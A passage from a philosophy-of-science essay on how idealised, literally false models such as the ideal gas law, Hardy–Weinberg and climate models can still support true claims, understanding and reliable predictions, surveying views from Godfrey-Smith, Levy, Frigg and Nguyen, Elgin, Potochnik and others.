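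Some of a model's errors can't be given a size, such as a percentage. For example, carbon dioxide turns into a liquid when compressed hard enough at room temperature, but the ideal gas model predicts that it will stay a gas.

### Turning the claim into a conditional

Godfrey-Smith proposes a different way to separate what modellers assert from what they only assume. In *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals* (2019), he argues that scientists can often express a model's result as "if A, then C", where A describes the imagined set-up and C is what would follow. For the large container, the claim is that if the molecules had no size and did not attract each other, the pressure would be 1.0007 atmospheres. A scientist can assert this without claiming that such molecules exist. In *Explanation by Idealized Theories* (2018), Niiniluoto also considers idealised laws as counterfactual conditionals,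 which can be true or close to the truth even though no real system meets their conditions.

The conditional has to be of this "would" kind. Logicians also use a simpler one, the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. Since molecules do have a size, the material conditional "if the molecules have no size, the pressure is a million atmospheres" would also be true.

A claim about imaginary molecules does not yet concern the gas in the container. It is just as true that point-like molecules would exert 49.2 atmospheres in the half-litre container, which is no help to anyone choosing a cylinder. Godfrey-Smith describes five steps that lead from the conditional to the actual world. For the large container they are:

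1. If the molecules had no size or attraction, the pressure would be 1.0007 atmospheres.
2. If they had approximately none, the pressure would be approximately 1.0007 atmospheres.
3. Either they do not have approximately none, or the pressure is approximately 1.0007 atmospheres.
4. They do have approximately none.
5. So the pressure is approximately 1.0007 atmospheres.

Step 2 does not follow logically from step 1, as Godfrey-Smith acknowledges. His counterexample is a credit card number, which is useless if it is only nearly right. The step is reasonable when small changes in the assumptions produce small changes in the result, and scientists sometimes have evidence that they do. For example, several models with different false assumptions may all lead to roughly the same result, which makes it more likely that the real system does too. For the gas, the evidence is the van der Waals equation,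 whose two corrections both shrink as the container grows.

Step 4 is awkward because the molecules in the two containers are identical, so they cannot have approximately no size in one and a considerable size in the other. Only the space around them differs. The volume they make unavailable to one another is about 0.2% of the large container and 8.5% of the small one. "Approximately no size" therefore has to mean something like "small compared with the space available", and a user who reads it that way has already begun to reinterpret the assumption.

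Niiniluoto discusses a more systematic method called concretisation, which the Poznań school of philosophers developed in the 1970s. It starts with an idealised law and replaces its false assumptions with more realistic ones. Niiniluoto says only that this may bring the law closer to the truth, and the gas example shows why he is right to be cautious. If a chemist corrects for the size of the molecules but not for their attraction, her figure for the half-litre container rises from 49.2 to 53.8 atmospheres, further from the 39.5 she is aiming at. The two idealisations affect the predicted pressure in opposite directions, so correcting only for size makes the prediction worse.

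Philosophers also disagree about whether conditionals like these are ever strictly true. Godfrey-Smith cites Alan Hájek's argument that most are false, because something else might always have happened. Even the prediction that a table with seven marbles will hold twelve after somebody adds five depends on how marbles and tables behave, not just on arithmetic. Godfrey-Smith suggests that counterfactuals may be better or worse without being true or false, although he does not insist on it. If he is right, someone who hopes to save veritism and accept only truths would have replaced a false claim about a gas with a good conditional that isn't true either. The conclusion in step 5 could still be true, but she would have reached it through a premise that isn't.

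### Keeping only the true part

Levy doubts that modellers need an imaginary gas. In *Modeling without models* (2014), he treats a model as a simplified description of the target itself, and he uses Stephen Yablo's idea of partial truth to explain how such a description can be informative. A statement is partly true if it is true about some of the things it concerns. Godfrey-Smith quotes Levy's example, "The number of planets in the solar system is nine" (astronomers now count eight). The sentence concerns both planets and numbers, so someone who thinks that numbers do not exist can still hold that it gets something right about the solar system.

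To apply the procedure, the user chooses a subject matter and keeps only what the model's full description implies about it. This works well for a model of how colon cancer starts, which Levy describes in *Models, Fictions & Realism*. Colon cells live in small pockets called crypts. Martin Nowak and his colleagues modelled a crypt as a single row of cells. At each step one cell divides, the cells to its right move along one place, and the cell at the far right dies. Nowak's group found that this arrangement makes cancer much less likely. Real crypts are not single rows, so the model is false about their shape. But if the chosen subject is how cells pass through the crypt, entering at one end and leaving at the other, the model may well be true.

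The ideal gas is a harder case. The model is correct if the subject is where pressure comes from, since pressure does come from many moving molecules hitting the walls, but it is wrong if the subject is the size of the molecules. The user usually wants a number, though, and the number has no true part. A pressure of 1.0007 atmospheres is false of the large container however narrowly she defines the subject. Its merit is that it is close to the real value, and Levy says explicitly that partial truth is not approximate truth. So the procedure counts the model's account of how a gas works as true, but not its predictions. Godfrey-Smith prefers to make approximation central largely for this reason.

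He also thinks that Levy treats modelling as more uniform than it is. Some modellers describe the Adriatic as if it held only two species of fish, which fits Levy's account. Others ask what would happen in any sea with two species, and look for a real sea afterwards. While the second group are building their model, there is no real sea that it is meant to be partly true of.

The truth in a model may also be spread across all of its assumptions, including the false ones. Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, imagines a model of who knows whom among six people. The model lists nine pairs of acquaintances, and each person appears in three of them. Two of the pairs are wrong, because the model pairs Bob with Fred and Erik with Charlie, when in fact Bob knows Charlie and Erik knows Fred. But each person does know three others. If a prediction depends only on that fact, the model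 predicts correctly because its list of pairs implies the fact without stating it. Saatsi calls such a model "inferentially veridical".

If the user crosses out the two false pairs and keeps the seven true ones, she loses the fact that mattered, because Bob, Fred, Erik and Charlie are left with two acquaintances each. A defender of partial truth could reply that she should have chosen a different subject, how many people each person knows, about which the model is entirely true. That is a fair reply, but she has to know which feature produces the prediction before she can choose that subject.

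### Applying a translation key

A description can be informative even when no part of it is literally true. Levy borrows an example from Kendall Walton: someone asks where Lecce is and is told that it is on the heel of the Italian boot. Italy has no heel, but anyone who has seen its outline will know where to look. Levy concedes that philosophers still have to explain how people get information from metaphors like this.

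Frigg and Nguyen offer an explanation for models. On their account, which builds on Elgin's, a model represents a target when four conditions hold:

1. The model denotes the target, much as a name denotes a person.
2. The model exemplifies certain features. It has them and draws attention to them, as a tailor's sample does with the colour of a cloth.
3. The model comes with a key, which associates those features with a second set of features.
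4. The model imputes at least one feature from the second set to the target.

On a world map with a scale of 1 millimetre to 10 miles, Chicago and London are about 40 centimetres apart, and a reader can use the key to convert this to 4,000 miles. Someone who concluded that the cities were 40 centimetres apart would have misunderstood how maps work, rather than found an error in this one. Similarly, a car's curved wing mirror makes the cars behind look smaller, and therefore further away, than they are. Some manufacturers engrave a warning on the glass that objects are closer than they appear. Frigg and Nguyen regard this warning as a key that lets a driver get accurate information from the mirror.

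When the key for translating a model's features into claims about the world pairs every feature with itself, the user is reading the model literally. Other keys can be complicated. Engineers who drag a model boat through a tank cannot just multiply the resistance by the difference in scale, because water's viscosity affects small objects disproportionately. They have to study how resistance changes with size to find the right conversion.

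A key for the ideal gas might turn "the molecules have no size or attraction" into "their size and attraction make little difference to the pressure", and "the pressure is 1.0007 atmospheres" into "the pressure is within 1% of 1.0007 atmospheres". Frigg and Nguyen discuss a similar reading by Michael Strevens, who takes an assumption that sets a factor to zero to mean that the factor makes no difference to the result. The philosopher Alan Musgrave suggested something similar for some assumptions in economics. With this key, everything the user claims about the large container is true. If she applies the same key to the half-litre container, her claims about what makes a difference and about the pressure are both false.

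One of the two claims can also be true while the other is false. Suppose somebody heats the half-litre container to 1,000 K, where RT is 82.06. The ideal gas law gives 164 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 165, so they agree to within 1% (assuming the van der Waals equation is reliable at that temperature). But the size of the molecules raises the pressure by about 15 atmospheres, and their attraction lowers it by about 14. A user who reads "no size" as "size makes little difference" has therefore said something false, while a user whose key covers only the pressure has not, even though both used the same equation and made the same correct prediction.

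Keys are more flexible than the other procedures. A user can write a limit on scope or a margin of error into a key, and Strevens's reading is one kind of key. The drawback is that Frigg and Nguyen give no general rule for choosing a key, because they say models and targets can be related in too many ways. Their four conditions set out what a user has to specify, but she can only find the right key by studying the target, such as gases, boats or trout.

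### Whether a restricted claim can still be wrong

People who read models charitably can protect them from any evidence. Each time a gas deviates from the ideal gas law, a defender could say that the law was never meant for that gas. The law would then be trivially true, because it would cover only the gases that fit it.

Jones replies with an imaginary pendulum. The scientists modelling it ignore air resistance as an idealisation, but they also mistakenly believe that a body's momentum depends on its temperature. Their equation therefore predicts that the pendulum will swing at a different rate when it is heated, even if its rod does not expand. This prediction is false, and the error has nothing to do with ignoring air resistance. The equation is therefore idealised, and its actual content is also false.

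This shows that idealised hypotheses can be wrong, but it helps less with the ideal gas law, which contains no such mistake. Carbon dioxide departs from the law because its molecules have size, attract each other or break some other simplifying assumption used to derive it. Premise 3 of Jones's argument excludes all such cases, so the actual content of the law can never be wrong about the pressure of carbon dioxide, though a chemist might reasonably want more from the law than that.

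Saatsi considers the related problem that any false assumption implies a weaker claim that is true. For example, "the molecules have no size" implies "the molecules have no size or they are far apart". If a model got something right merely by implying some truth, no model could fail. Saatsi answers that the weaker claim must produce the prediction when combined with the actual laws of nature. "The molecules are small compared with the gaps between them" passes this test, since the laws of mechanics, with some further assumptions, lead from it to a pressure near RT/V. Ptolemy's model of the solar system, in which planets ride on circles upon circles, made impressive predictions but fails the test, because no correct law leads from what it gets right about the planets to where they appear in the sky.

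A user can keep her claim from being trivially true by stating in advance where the model applies, without defining those limits by the model's success. For example, she could claim that the ideal gas law is right to within 1% for a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K in more than 10.4 litres, and a pressure measurement could show that she was wrong. The claim that the law is right for "sufficiently ideal" gases is trivial unless she can identify those gases before measuring the pressure.

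The same precaution applies to keys. Someone could make the ideal gas law give the right pressure in the half-litre container by adding the instruction "multiply by 0.80", but that factor comes from the one pressure it is supposed to predict, so the match doesn't test it. The engineers' rule for model boats is also a correction, but it can turn out to be wrong because it applies to ships that nobody has built yet.

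### Infinite populations

Elgin objects that no population is nearly infinite, which is a problem for several of the procedures. If a biologist limits the Hardy–Weinberg model to infinite populations, it applies to no real population. If she uses Godfrey-Smith's five steps, she cannot complete step 4, because a lake with a million trout does not contain approximately infinitely many.

She can look at the model's results instead of its assumption. As the population grows, drift shrinks and the results get as close as she likes to those of the infinite model, although the population never gets closer to infinity. She can therefore read "infinite" as "large enough for drift to be negligible", a kind of rule that Frigg and Nguyen call a limit key. They interpret the Ising model of magnets, which physicists set on an infinite grid, in the same way. Users of that model claim only that a magnet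 is big enough for its edges not to matter.

In some physical theories, nobody can check this by replacing infinity with a finite number. Physicists who study large collections of particles often let the number of particles and the volume both go to infinity while the density stays the same, and they cannot get the same model by choosing a huge finite number instead. Saatsi suggests that the infinite model may be indispensable for reasoning about such systems, even though the laws of nature would give the same results for a large finite one. Physicists would then need other theoretical grounds for believing that the results are the same. He leaves the details to future work, so his answer for these models is promising but incomplete.

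A limit key also has to be checked separately for each claim. The Hardy–Weinberg model implies that the frequency of an allele will be the same in the next generation, and for a million trout this is very nearly right. It also implies that the frequency will stay the same forever, which is false for any finite population, however large. If only chance is at work, one of the two alleles will eventually disappear, although with a million trout this would typically take millions of generations. A fisheries biologist can therefore read "infinite" as "large enough", but someone who wants to know what happens in the very long run cannot.

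### Keys that nobody has written down

Models rarely come with an explicit key for translating their features into claims about the world, like the warning on a wing mirror that objects are closer than they appear. Frigg and Nguyen argue that the key can be implicit, and that students learn it by working with models. For example, nobody who understands mechanics takes a model with a point-like sun to mean that the real sun has zero diameter.

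Godfrey-Smith is less confident that models come with interpretations. People can use the same system of equations in different ways, and scientists often move one from field to field. Biologists took game theory from economics and adapted it to evolution, and economists then borrowed the adapted version. With a computer model, somebody also has to decide which steps of the program represent something in the world and which only carry out the calculation. Godfrey-Smith allows that his disagreement with people who count the interpretation as part of the model may be partly about the word "model". On either definition, two people can use the same equations and make different claims.

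This happens even with the ideal gas law. Jones quotes an introductory chemistry textbook that says the law is valid for any pressure, volume and temperature. A more advanced one applies it to real gases at around one atmosphere or less and near room temperature. A physics textbook says it holds at low densities. Suppose one chemist learned the law from the introductory chemistry book and another from the advanced one, and both calculate a pressure of 49.2 atmospheres for the half-litre container. If the gauge shows about 39.5, the first chemist has to say that the law is wrong, while the second can say that it does not apply.

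Measuring the gas more carefully will not settle who is right about what the law means. One could ask what most chemists would say, and they would probably side with the advanced book. In a newer field, where users have not worked out the exceptions, there may be no such agreement, and the model may have no definite real content for the disputed cases. But anyone relying on a particular chemist's calculation does not need to know what the whole profession means by the law. They can ask her, before she looks at the gauge, which readings would show that she was wrong.

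## Whether false models can give understanding

Chemists use the ideal gas law to explain the behaviour of gases as well as to predict it. Suppose a chemist compresses a mole of carbon dioxide from 24.6 litres to 12.3 at a constant 300 K, and the pressure roughly doubles. When a student asks why, she tells him to think of the molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. The same number of molecules are now in half the space, so they hit each patch of wall twice as often. The student seems to understand something he didn't before. But real molecules have a size and attract each other, and according to the van der Waals equation the pressure rises by a factor of 1.992 rather than 2.

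Factivism is the view that understanding must consist of truths, or at least near-truths. It applies veritism to understanding, and much of the debate over whether to give up veritism or literalism has been about whether factivism is right.

### Elgin's felicitous falsehoods

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, denies that an explanation like the chemist's has to be true to give understanding. A felicitous falsehood, as she defined it in *True Enough*, is an inaccurate representation whose inaccuracy does not undermine its function in inquiry. In 2022 she makes the stronger claim that good models help people understand things because they are inaccurate. On her view, scientists not only may but should neglect the details that a model leaves out.

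Elgin's argument is about patterns, and one of her examples is a dripping tap. Just before a drop breaks off, the thread of water holding it is much longer than it is wide, so physicists treat it as a line with no width and ignore gravity. Their simplified equations explain why different liquids, dripping in different circumstances, have the same shape at the breaking point. A complete description would include the nozzle, gravity, and the speed and curvature of the water at every instant, and would differ for every tap. She sees no reason to think that people with all these descriptions would notice what the drops have in common.

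The rule that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure isn't exactly right for any gas, but it shows what gases have in common. According to the van der Waals equation, halving the volume multiplies the pressure by 1.992 for carbon dioxide and 2.002 for helium, with different figures for other gases.

Elgin objects to using the most accurate equation available and ignoring the parts that aren't needed, because this gives people too much information. For gases, that equation would be the virial equation, which for one mole is PV = RT(1 + B/V + C/V² + …). Physicists can make it as precise as they like by adding terms that describe how the molecules affect one another in pairs, in threes and so on. Elgin cites a rule of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should not say more than the purpose requires. A student who is shown a long row of terms will assume that they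 all matter. Elgin thinks the rule holds for private thought too, because people see how things are related more easily when the irrelevant factors are removed.

These examples are good evidence that leaving things out helps. It is less clear that they show that falsehood helps, as Elgin's stronger claim requires. She recognises that omission differs from falsehood, since every description omits something without thereby being false. But physicists learn something true from the model of the drop, namely that gravity makes no difference to the drop's shape at the breaking point.

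### Potochnik on complex causes and limited minds

In the 2026 conference paper *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues more directly that the falsehood itself contributes to understanding. Accuracy is not enough for an explanation to succeed, because the explanation must also help someone understand something, and understanding is a state of mind. Any event has many causes, and people can take in only a few at once. A false assumption lets them focus on the causes that interest them without having to describe the others accurately.

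Potochnik's best example comes from biology. Biologists use game theory to explain why animals or bacteria cooperate, and they assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Real traits are inherited in more complicated ways, but biologists can't leave inheritance out, because the model needs some rule for how strategies spread. Potochnik thinks the false assumption is informative because it indicates that a species' actual system of inheritance does not stop it from fitting the pattern the model describes. With the real genetics, the explanation would be more accurate about one species but would no longer apply to both bacteria and governments.

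Potochnik's 2017 book gave two reasons for idealising, that the world is complex and that human minds are limited. Elgin agrees with both points but objects to the emphasis on limits, which she thinks makes models sound like crutches. She thinks they are more like telescopes and calculus. A telescope shows people what nobody could see without one, whereas glasses bring poor eyesight up to the normal standard. Calculus, similarly, let physicists work out things they could not before, and nobody expects a finished physics to discard it as a crutch.

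A mind without human limits could solve the full equations for every dripping tap, solve them again with gravity removed, and find that the shape at the breaking point was the same. It would learn what physicists learn from the idealised model without describing a real drop as free of gravity. This suggests that Potochnik is right about why people need the falsehood. Elgin is also right that the pattern is real, and that even this mind would miss it if it never compared one tap with another.

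Potochnik also thinks that veritists should have to justify their view, whereas philosophers have usually treated it as the natural one, to be given up only if idealisations force them to. Her reason is that veritism leaves some of what scientists do unexplained. Scientists keep using the ideal gas law when better equations are available, and they keep several accounts of the same thing without trying to merge them. Their explanations also depend on what they want to know. In North America, for example, mountain bluebirds settle in burnt areas soon after a wildfire, and more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. One biologist may ask what makes the western birds aggressive, while another asks why some of them stay put, and each will idealise different things.

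The bluebird example poses little problem for veritists, since a person who cares only about truth still has to choose which truths to look for. It is harder for them to explain why scientists still use the ideal gas law. Potochnik does not claim that veritists can't explain this, and she agrees that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy. But she rejects one defense of veritism, that the ideal gas law is true of a pattern, though not of any gas. The chemist was explaining what happened in a real container, and the gas in it does not consist of points.

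Philosophers disagree about whether scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, can give up veritism. Martín Villuendas (2025), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that factivism combines veritism with realism and that each requires the other. Potochnik thinks that realists can give up veritism, because scientists can gain knowledge of patterns while misdescribing the things that display them. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, keeps both realism and factivism. He argues that models can be inaccurate throughout and still belong to a science that aims at true understanding and often achieves it.

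### The falsehood as a convenience

In *Idealizations and Understanding*, Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) argue that scientists keep the ideal gas law because its false assumptions are convenient. They think only the truths that these assumptions help people reach are valuable for understanding. They call the three steps of their argument downplaying, de-idealising and demythologising.

Downplaying means showing that the assumption only makes a calculation easier or a fact easier to notice, in this case the fact that the attraction between molecules hardly matters at low density. De-idealising means deriving the same fact from a more accurate starting point, the virial equation. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, the coefficient B in that equation is about −0.10 litres (calculated from the van der Waals constants), so the term B/V lowers the pressure by about 0.8% in 12.3 litres and by half as much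 in twice the volume. The corrections therefore fade as the container grows. The last step, demythologising, means pointing out that the idealisation is right about attraction only because it agrees with the better equation, and that it would have been misleading if the corrections had not faded.

Elgin could reply that noticing what matters is a large part of understanding. In response, Sullivan and Khalifa imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by picturing the particles as a community that has banished Einstein. The story helps these people, but it would be strange to count it as a contribution to physics. Sullivan and Khalifa propose that accepting a claim is a valuable means to knowledge only if the claim is approximately true and has valuable consequences.

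That proposal excludes felicitous falsehoods by definition, so it can't count as evidence against them. The Einstein story is also a poor comparison, because it has no connection with how gases behave. A physicist who assumes that molecules don't interact, by contrast, can calculate the right pressure for a large container and explain why the result will be wrong for a small one.

Their argument is stronger for a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two types of people on a grid and let anyone move if fewer than 30% of their neighbours were of their own type. The grid ends up segregated, although nobody on it wants that much separation. Real people can't move so freely, and in cities such as Baltimore the law helped to keep them apart. Later researchers replaced Schelling's single preference with preferences taken from surveys and still found that these contribute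 to segregation. If they had found that all segregation came from racist institutions or prejudice, Schelling's grid would have been no reason to doubt it. The grid shows how mild preferences could divide a city, but we need evidence about actual cities to know whether this happened.

Many people feel they understand a gas better through the simple law than through the virial equation. Sullivan and Khalifa suggest that these people are confusing understanding a model with understanding what it represents. They grant that scientists can't learn anything from a model they can't follow, but deny that this makes being easy to follow a kind of knowledge. They say they are only shifting the burden of proof to people like Elgin. Potochnik puts the burden on Sullivan and Khalifa's side, and neither argument establishes where it belongs.

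Christopher Pincock, who also defends a truth requirement, gives idealisations a more specific role. In *A Defense of Truth as a Necessary Condition on Scientific Explanation* (2020), he argues that a claim scientists use but believe to be false typically has some function other than representing the world, so the explanation itself consists only of truths. Potochnik's biological example is a problem for this view, because the assumption about inheritance does seem to represent something, though wrongly.

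### Replacing the falsehood or reinterpreting it

Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, argues that Elgin has not shown that anyone needs the falsehoods, since scientists could use suitably qualified truths instead. He adds that a student who thinks PV = nRT is exactly right understands gases better after learning that it is only approximate. Anyone who recognises an idealisation as such grasps a truth, so he thinks some truth will always be worth more than the bare falsehood. Chemists often present the ideal gas law as a limit that real gases approach as their pressure falls towards zero, and in that form the law is true.

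He also answers the argument from Grice. If a long equation wrongly suggests that every term matters, the speaker can add that most of them don't. Also, what a sentence suggests to a listener concerns communication, not what the speaker understands. Elgin could answer this second point if Grice's rule also applies to private thought, but she only suggests that it does, and whether it does is partly a question for psychologists.

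Frigg and Nguyen argue instead that the model was never false of its target. They use Elgin's own example of a caricature that gives a politician an enormous nose. The artist may be saying that the man is nosy, and if he is, the drawing is accurate. Elgin's theory of representation allows this reading, since it lets a model attribute to its target either the features it displays or "related ones". Frigg and Nguyen conclude that her theory gives her no reason to read models literally, and so no reason to give up veritism. They would rather change how people read models than give up veritism, because so much other philosophy assumes it. That is a reason to try reinterpreting models first, but it is not evidence that the reinterpretation is correct.

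### What the chemist should believe, accept and assert

On Elgin's view, the chemist accepts that the molecules are points and reasons from that claim, but she believes that their size and attraction are negligible at the precision she needs. When she says "the molecules are points", she is "professing" the claim rather than asserting it. Elgin uses this word for making a claim available as a premise for a particular purpose. For Elgin, the false claim is part of what the student comes to understand. Potochnik also makes it part of the explanation, and describes such explanations more bluntly, saying "we lie a little bit."

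If Frigg and Nguyen are right, the chemist accepts, believes and asserts the same thing, that the molecules' size and attraction to each other make little difference here and the pressure should therefore about double. So nothing she accepts about the gas is false. A student who concludes from the model that molecules have no size has misread it.

Sullivan and Khalifa think she should believe that the corrections are small at these volumes and that the hits on the wall have roughly doubled. In their view, the student's understanding consists of these truths, and once he had grasped them she could stop talking about points. Nawar thinks she should believe much the same and add "approximately" when she asserts the law. If she needs the exact equation for a calculation, he thinks she may accept it without believing it.

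They can all let her believe that size and attraction make little difference in these containers without wanting her to believe that molecules are points. Elgin says that nobody concludes from the success of the ideal gas law that molecules do not attract each other, only that the attraction is negligible. Diagrams of the earth's orbit usually show a long ellipse, although the real orbit is almost a circle. Elgin says that these diagrams are correct when interpreted properly, as meaning only that the orbit is an ellipse. Frigg and Nguyen could say the same.

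Much of the dispute is therefore about words. The student would answer an exam question about gases the same way whether "the molecules are points" was part of his understanding or only helped him reach it. "Veritism" also has more than one meaning. Frigg and Nguyen take it to forbid accepting falsehoods, which makes the three claims about models contradict one another. Nawar takes it to forbid only believing falsehoods, so a biologist could accept a literal reading of a false model and still be a veritist. This removes the contradiction without any reinterpretation.

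One disagreement that isn't just about words is whether scientists could always replace a model's false assumption with a true one and reach the same conclusions. The answer depends on the model, and philosophers can only find out by trying the replacement case by case.

### Whether acceptance is still needed

A non-literal reading tells the chemist what to conclude from the model, but she has to work through the model first. A common derivation of the ideal gas law follows one molecule bouncing between opposite walls of a box. If the box has length L and the molecule has speed v, it returns to the same wall every 2L/v seconds. Each time it hits the wall, its momentum changes by 2mv, where m is its mass. Dividing that change by the time between hits gives an average force of mv²/L. Adding up the forces from all the molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives the pressure.

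The derivation assumes that a molecule crosses the box without hitting another, as it would if molecules were points. A cubic box of 24.6 litres is about 29 centimetres across, and in carbon dioxide at this pressure a molecule typically travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions. So "the molecule crosses the box in L/v seconds" is not even roughly true of any molecule in the gas. The total still comes out right because collisions pass momentum from one molecule to another without destroying it. The chemist can therefore give a true interpretation to the final result, that size makes little difference to the pressure of this gas, but not to every step leading to it.

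Frigg and Nguyen could reply that this step is about an imaginary gas, and that the chemist can believe it because it is true of that gas. This describes what she is doing reasonably well, but she must still be willing to let a calculation about an imaginary gas settle what she says about a real one, which is a policy of relying on the model for a purpose. She therefore still accepts something, but it is now the model as a guide to the real gas instead of a false sentence about that gas.

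In this case she could avoid the false step. If she counts only the molecules close enough to the wall to hit it in the next instant, she can show that halving the volume roughly doubles the number of hits, without assuming that any molecule has crossed the box. This supports Nawar's claim that scientists can replace such falsehoods. But physicists may have no substitute for some of the infinite models they use for large collections of particles. Someone using one of those models would still have to reason from assumptions she does not believe about the target, even if she read the finished model non-literally.

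## Predicting and deciding with a model known to be false

A chemist who uses a calculation about an imaginary gas to draw conclusions about a real one needs a reason to expect a good answer that doesn't rely on the calculation describing the real gas correctly. She needs a stronger reason if anything expensive depends on the answer.

### Adequacy for purpose

One such reason is that the model is good enough for the job, which philosophers of science call adequacy for purpose. A model is adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a particular way and in particular circumstances are very likely to achieve that purpose.

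A model's usefulness depends on more than how closely it matches its target. A very accurate flood model that takes a month to run is no use to an official who has to decide tonight whether to evacuate a town. The same error can also be serious for one user and harmless for another. A weather model that always predicts temperatures two degrees too high will mislead a farmer who reads the raw figures, but not a forecaster who subtracts two degrees.

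Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, applies this standard to data as well as models. One NASA dataset gives an estimate of the global temperature, with a margin of error, for every year since 1880. Many of these margins overlap, so a researcher can't use the dataset to rank all the years from hottest to coldest. But the margins for 2000 and 2015 are far apart, so she can probably use it to show that 2015 was hotter, if she first checks how NASA handled gaps and errors in the thermometer readings.

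A climate model can be fit for one use and unfit for another. These models divide the atmosphere, land and oceans into a grid and calculate how heat, air and water move around it. *Climate Models for Guiding Action*, by Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard, discusses how they treat the Great Lakes of North America. Some include only a one-dimensional lake surface, or fill the space with patches of ocean. That may be good enough for estimating climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles and stays there. The details of a few lakes hardly affect that global figure. But projecting rain and snow in Michigan or Wisconsin requires a model with three-dimensional lakes, because rain and snow there depend on exchanges of heat and moisture between lake, land and air.

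A planner in Michigan could easily mistake the lakes on a climate model's map for accurate local detail. Winsberg and colleagues use the term "pseudo-detail" for small features that are badly distorted but help a model get larger things right. For example, some climate modellers deal with a mismatch between their land and ocean grids by putting wetlands along coasts that have none. John von Neumann's team did something similar when simulating shock waves during the Manhattan Project. Their grid was too coarse to capture a shock, and the calculation produced spurious oscillations around it, so they gave the fluid a viscosity far higher than any real fluid would have. This made the simulation more reliable, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to learn about viscosity.

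This makes it harder to use models that somebody else built. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluating data when one group generates the data and another uses them. The people who know where the data are distorted are then different from those who know what the data will be used for.

The most direct way to test whether a model is adequate for its purpose is to use it many times and count the successes, as a wind farm's owner can with forecasts of the next day's output. (Some economists have argued that a model needs no other support than successful predictions.) Nobody can test projections of the climate in 2100 this way. Modellers project the climate under several paths for greenhouse-gas emissions, at most one of which will occur. They can check that a model reproduces the temperatures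 of the last century, but this is a different and probably easier task than the one its users care about. So they also need to know how much the model's results depend on its false assumptions.

### Removing an idealisation to see whether the result survives

Scientists can sometimes easily check how much a false assumption affects a model's prediction by replacing it with a more realistic one. If a geneticist replaces the infinite population in the Hardy–Weinberg model with a thousand breeding parents, the predicted share of mixed genotypes rises only from 48% to 48.02%. Many philosophers have treated this kind of replacement, called de-idealisation, as the standard way to justify using a model with false assumptions.

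Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that a model's false assumptions are usually easy to replace. Economists often say that a result holds "other things being equal", and Knuuttila and Morgan, following Marcel Boumans, point out that this phrase covers different kinds of assumption. The modeller may assume that some factors are absent. If she puts them back, they may interact with the rest of the model, and she then has to rebuild it. She may leave out other factors because each is tiny, although together they may not be. She may also hold a varying quantity constant. Replacing an average with a range of values might take an afternoon, but replacing perfect knowledge with partial ignorance could take years.

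Their best example is the economist Frank Knight, who gave his imaginary economic man perfect knowledge and foresight. Knight later described this man as a slot machine, with no intelligence or power of reasoning, since someone who already knows everything has nothing to work out. Giving him some uncertainty about the future would not be enough to make him realistic, because an economist would also have to give him a mind.

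Some assumptions also have no obvious realistic counterpart. Anna Alexandrova, whose work Knuuttila and Morgan cite, discusses economic models in which each person's valuation of something is drawn from a probability distribution. A modeller can make that distribution smooth or lumpy, but it is hard to say which is more realistic, because people may not form their valuations that way. Knuuttila and Morgan add that scientists often start with a simple model instead of stripping down a detailed one, in which case there is no fuller version to go back to.

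Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that de-idealisation is less demanding than critics suggest. Nobody has a complete and accurate description of any system, so de-idealising a model cannot require comparing it with one. It is enough to show that the model is close, in the respects that matter, to a more realistic one, which may itself be idealised, as the van der Waals equation is.

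Physicists can sometimes make such a comparison even when they cannot remove the assumption from the original model. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they implied that a black hole contains a singularity, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. For a long time, physicists suspected that the singularity was a product of the symmetry. They couldn't relax the symmetry a little at a time, because the equations were too difficult to solve without it. In the 1960s, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used mathematics that did not require symmetry to prove that singularities arise under much more general conditions. Their theorems define a singularity differently, as a place where paths through spacetime come to an end. The check therefore works only if the two definitions are close enough, as Luo and Chua think they are.

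Luo and Chua also count a long record of comparing a model with measurements as de-idealisation, provided that the gap between them shrinks as scientists refine the model. When Newton's followers first calculated how fast the moon's orbit rotates, they got about half the observed rate, and some began to doubt the law of gravitation. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation a stage further and the discrepancy disappeared. By contrast, physicists gave up Niels Bohr's model of the atom. It had predicted one important constant correctly to three figures, and adding relativity improved it, but other discrepancies remained after every refinement.

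Their example of the Ising model, the grid that physicists use to study magnets, seems weaker at first. Physicists in the 1960s also applied it to gases near the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Experiments gave a value of about 4.2 for a number describing how pressure varies with volume there. Older theories predicted 3 and the Ising model predicted 5.2, so its error was only slightly smaller, at 1.0 instead of 1.2. Luo and Chua put more weight on the fact that better calculations and experiments later brought the model's prediction and the measured value closer together.

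The two pairs of philosophers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Luo and Chua accept that scientists can rarely reverse all of a model's idealisations, and Knuuttila and Morgan do not deny that scientists can learn from partial changes. But scientists have no measurements of the climate of 2100 to compare a model's predictions with, so they mainly have to compare the model with other models.

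### Comparing models that make different false assumptions

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If several models with different false assumptions all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one of those assumptions.

The word "independent" is essential here. Suppose five models answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. Both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all answer yes, the odds that yes is correct are therefore about 1,000 to 1.

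Now suppose that all five models treat clouds the same way, and that this treatment has a 10% chance of making them all wrong. Suppose also that their other parts are slightly more reliable than before, so each model still has a 20% chance of error overall. The chance that all five are wrong is now just over 10%, and the chance that all five are right is about 50%. If the five models agree, the odds that they are right are now only 5 to 1. Adding a sixth model with the same treatment of clouds would not help rule out the shared error, however different its other assumptions were.

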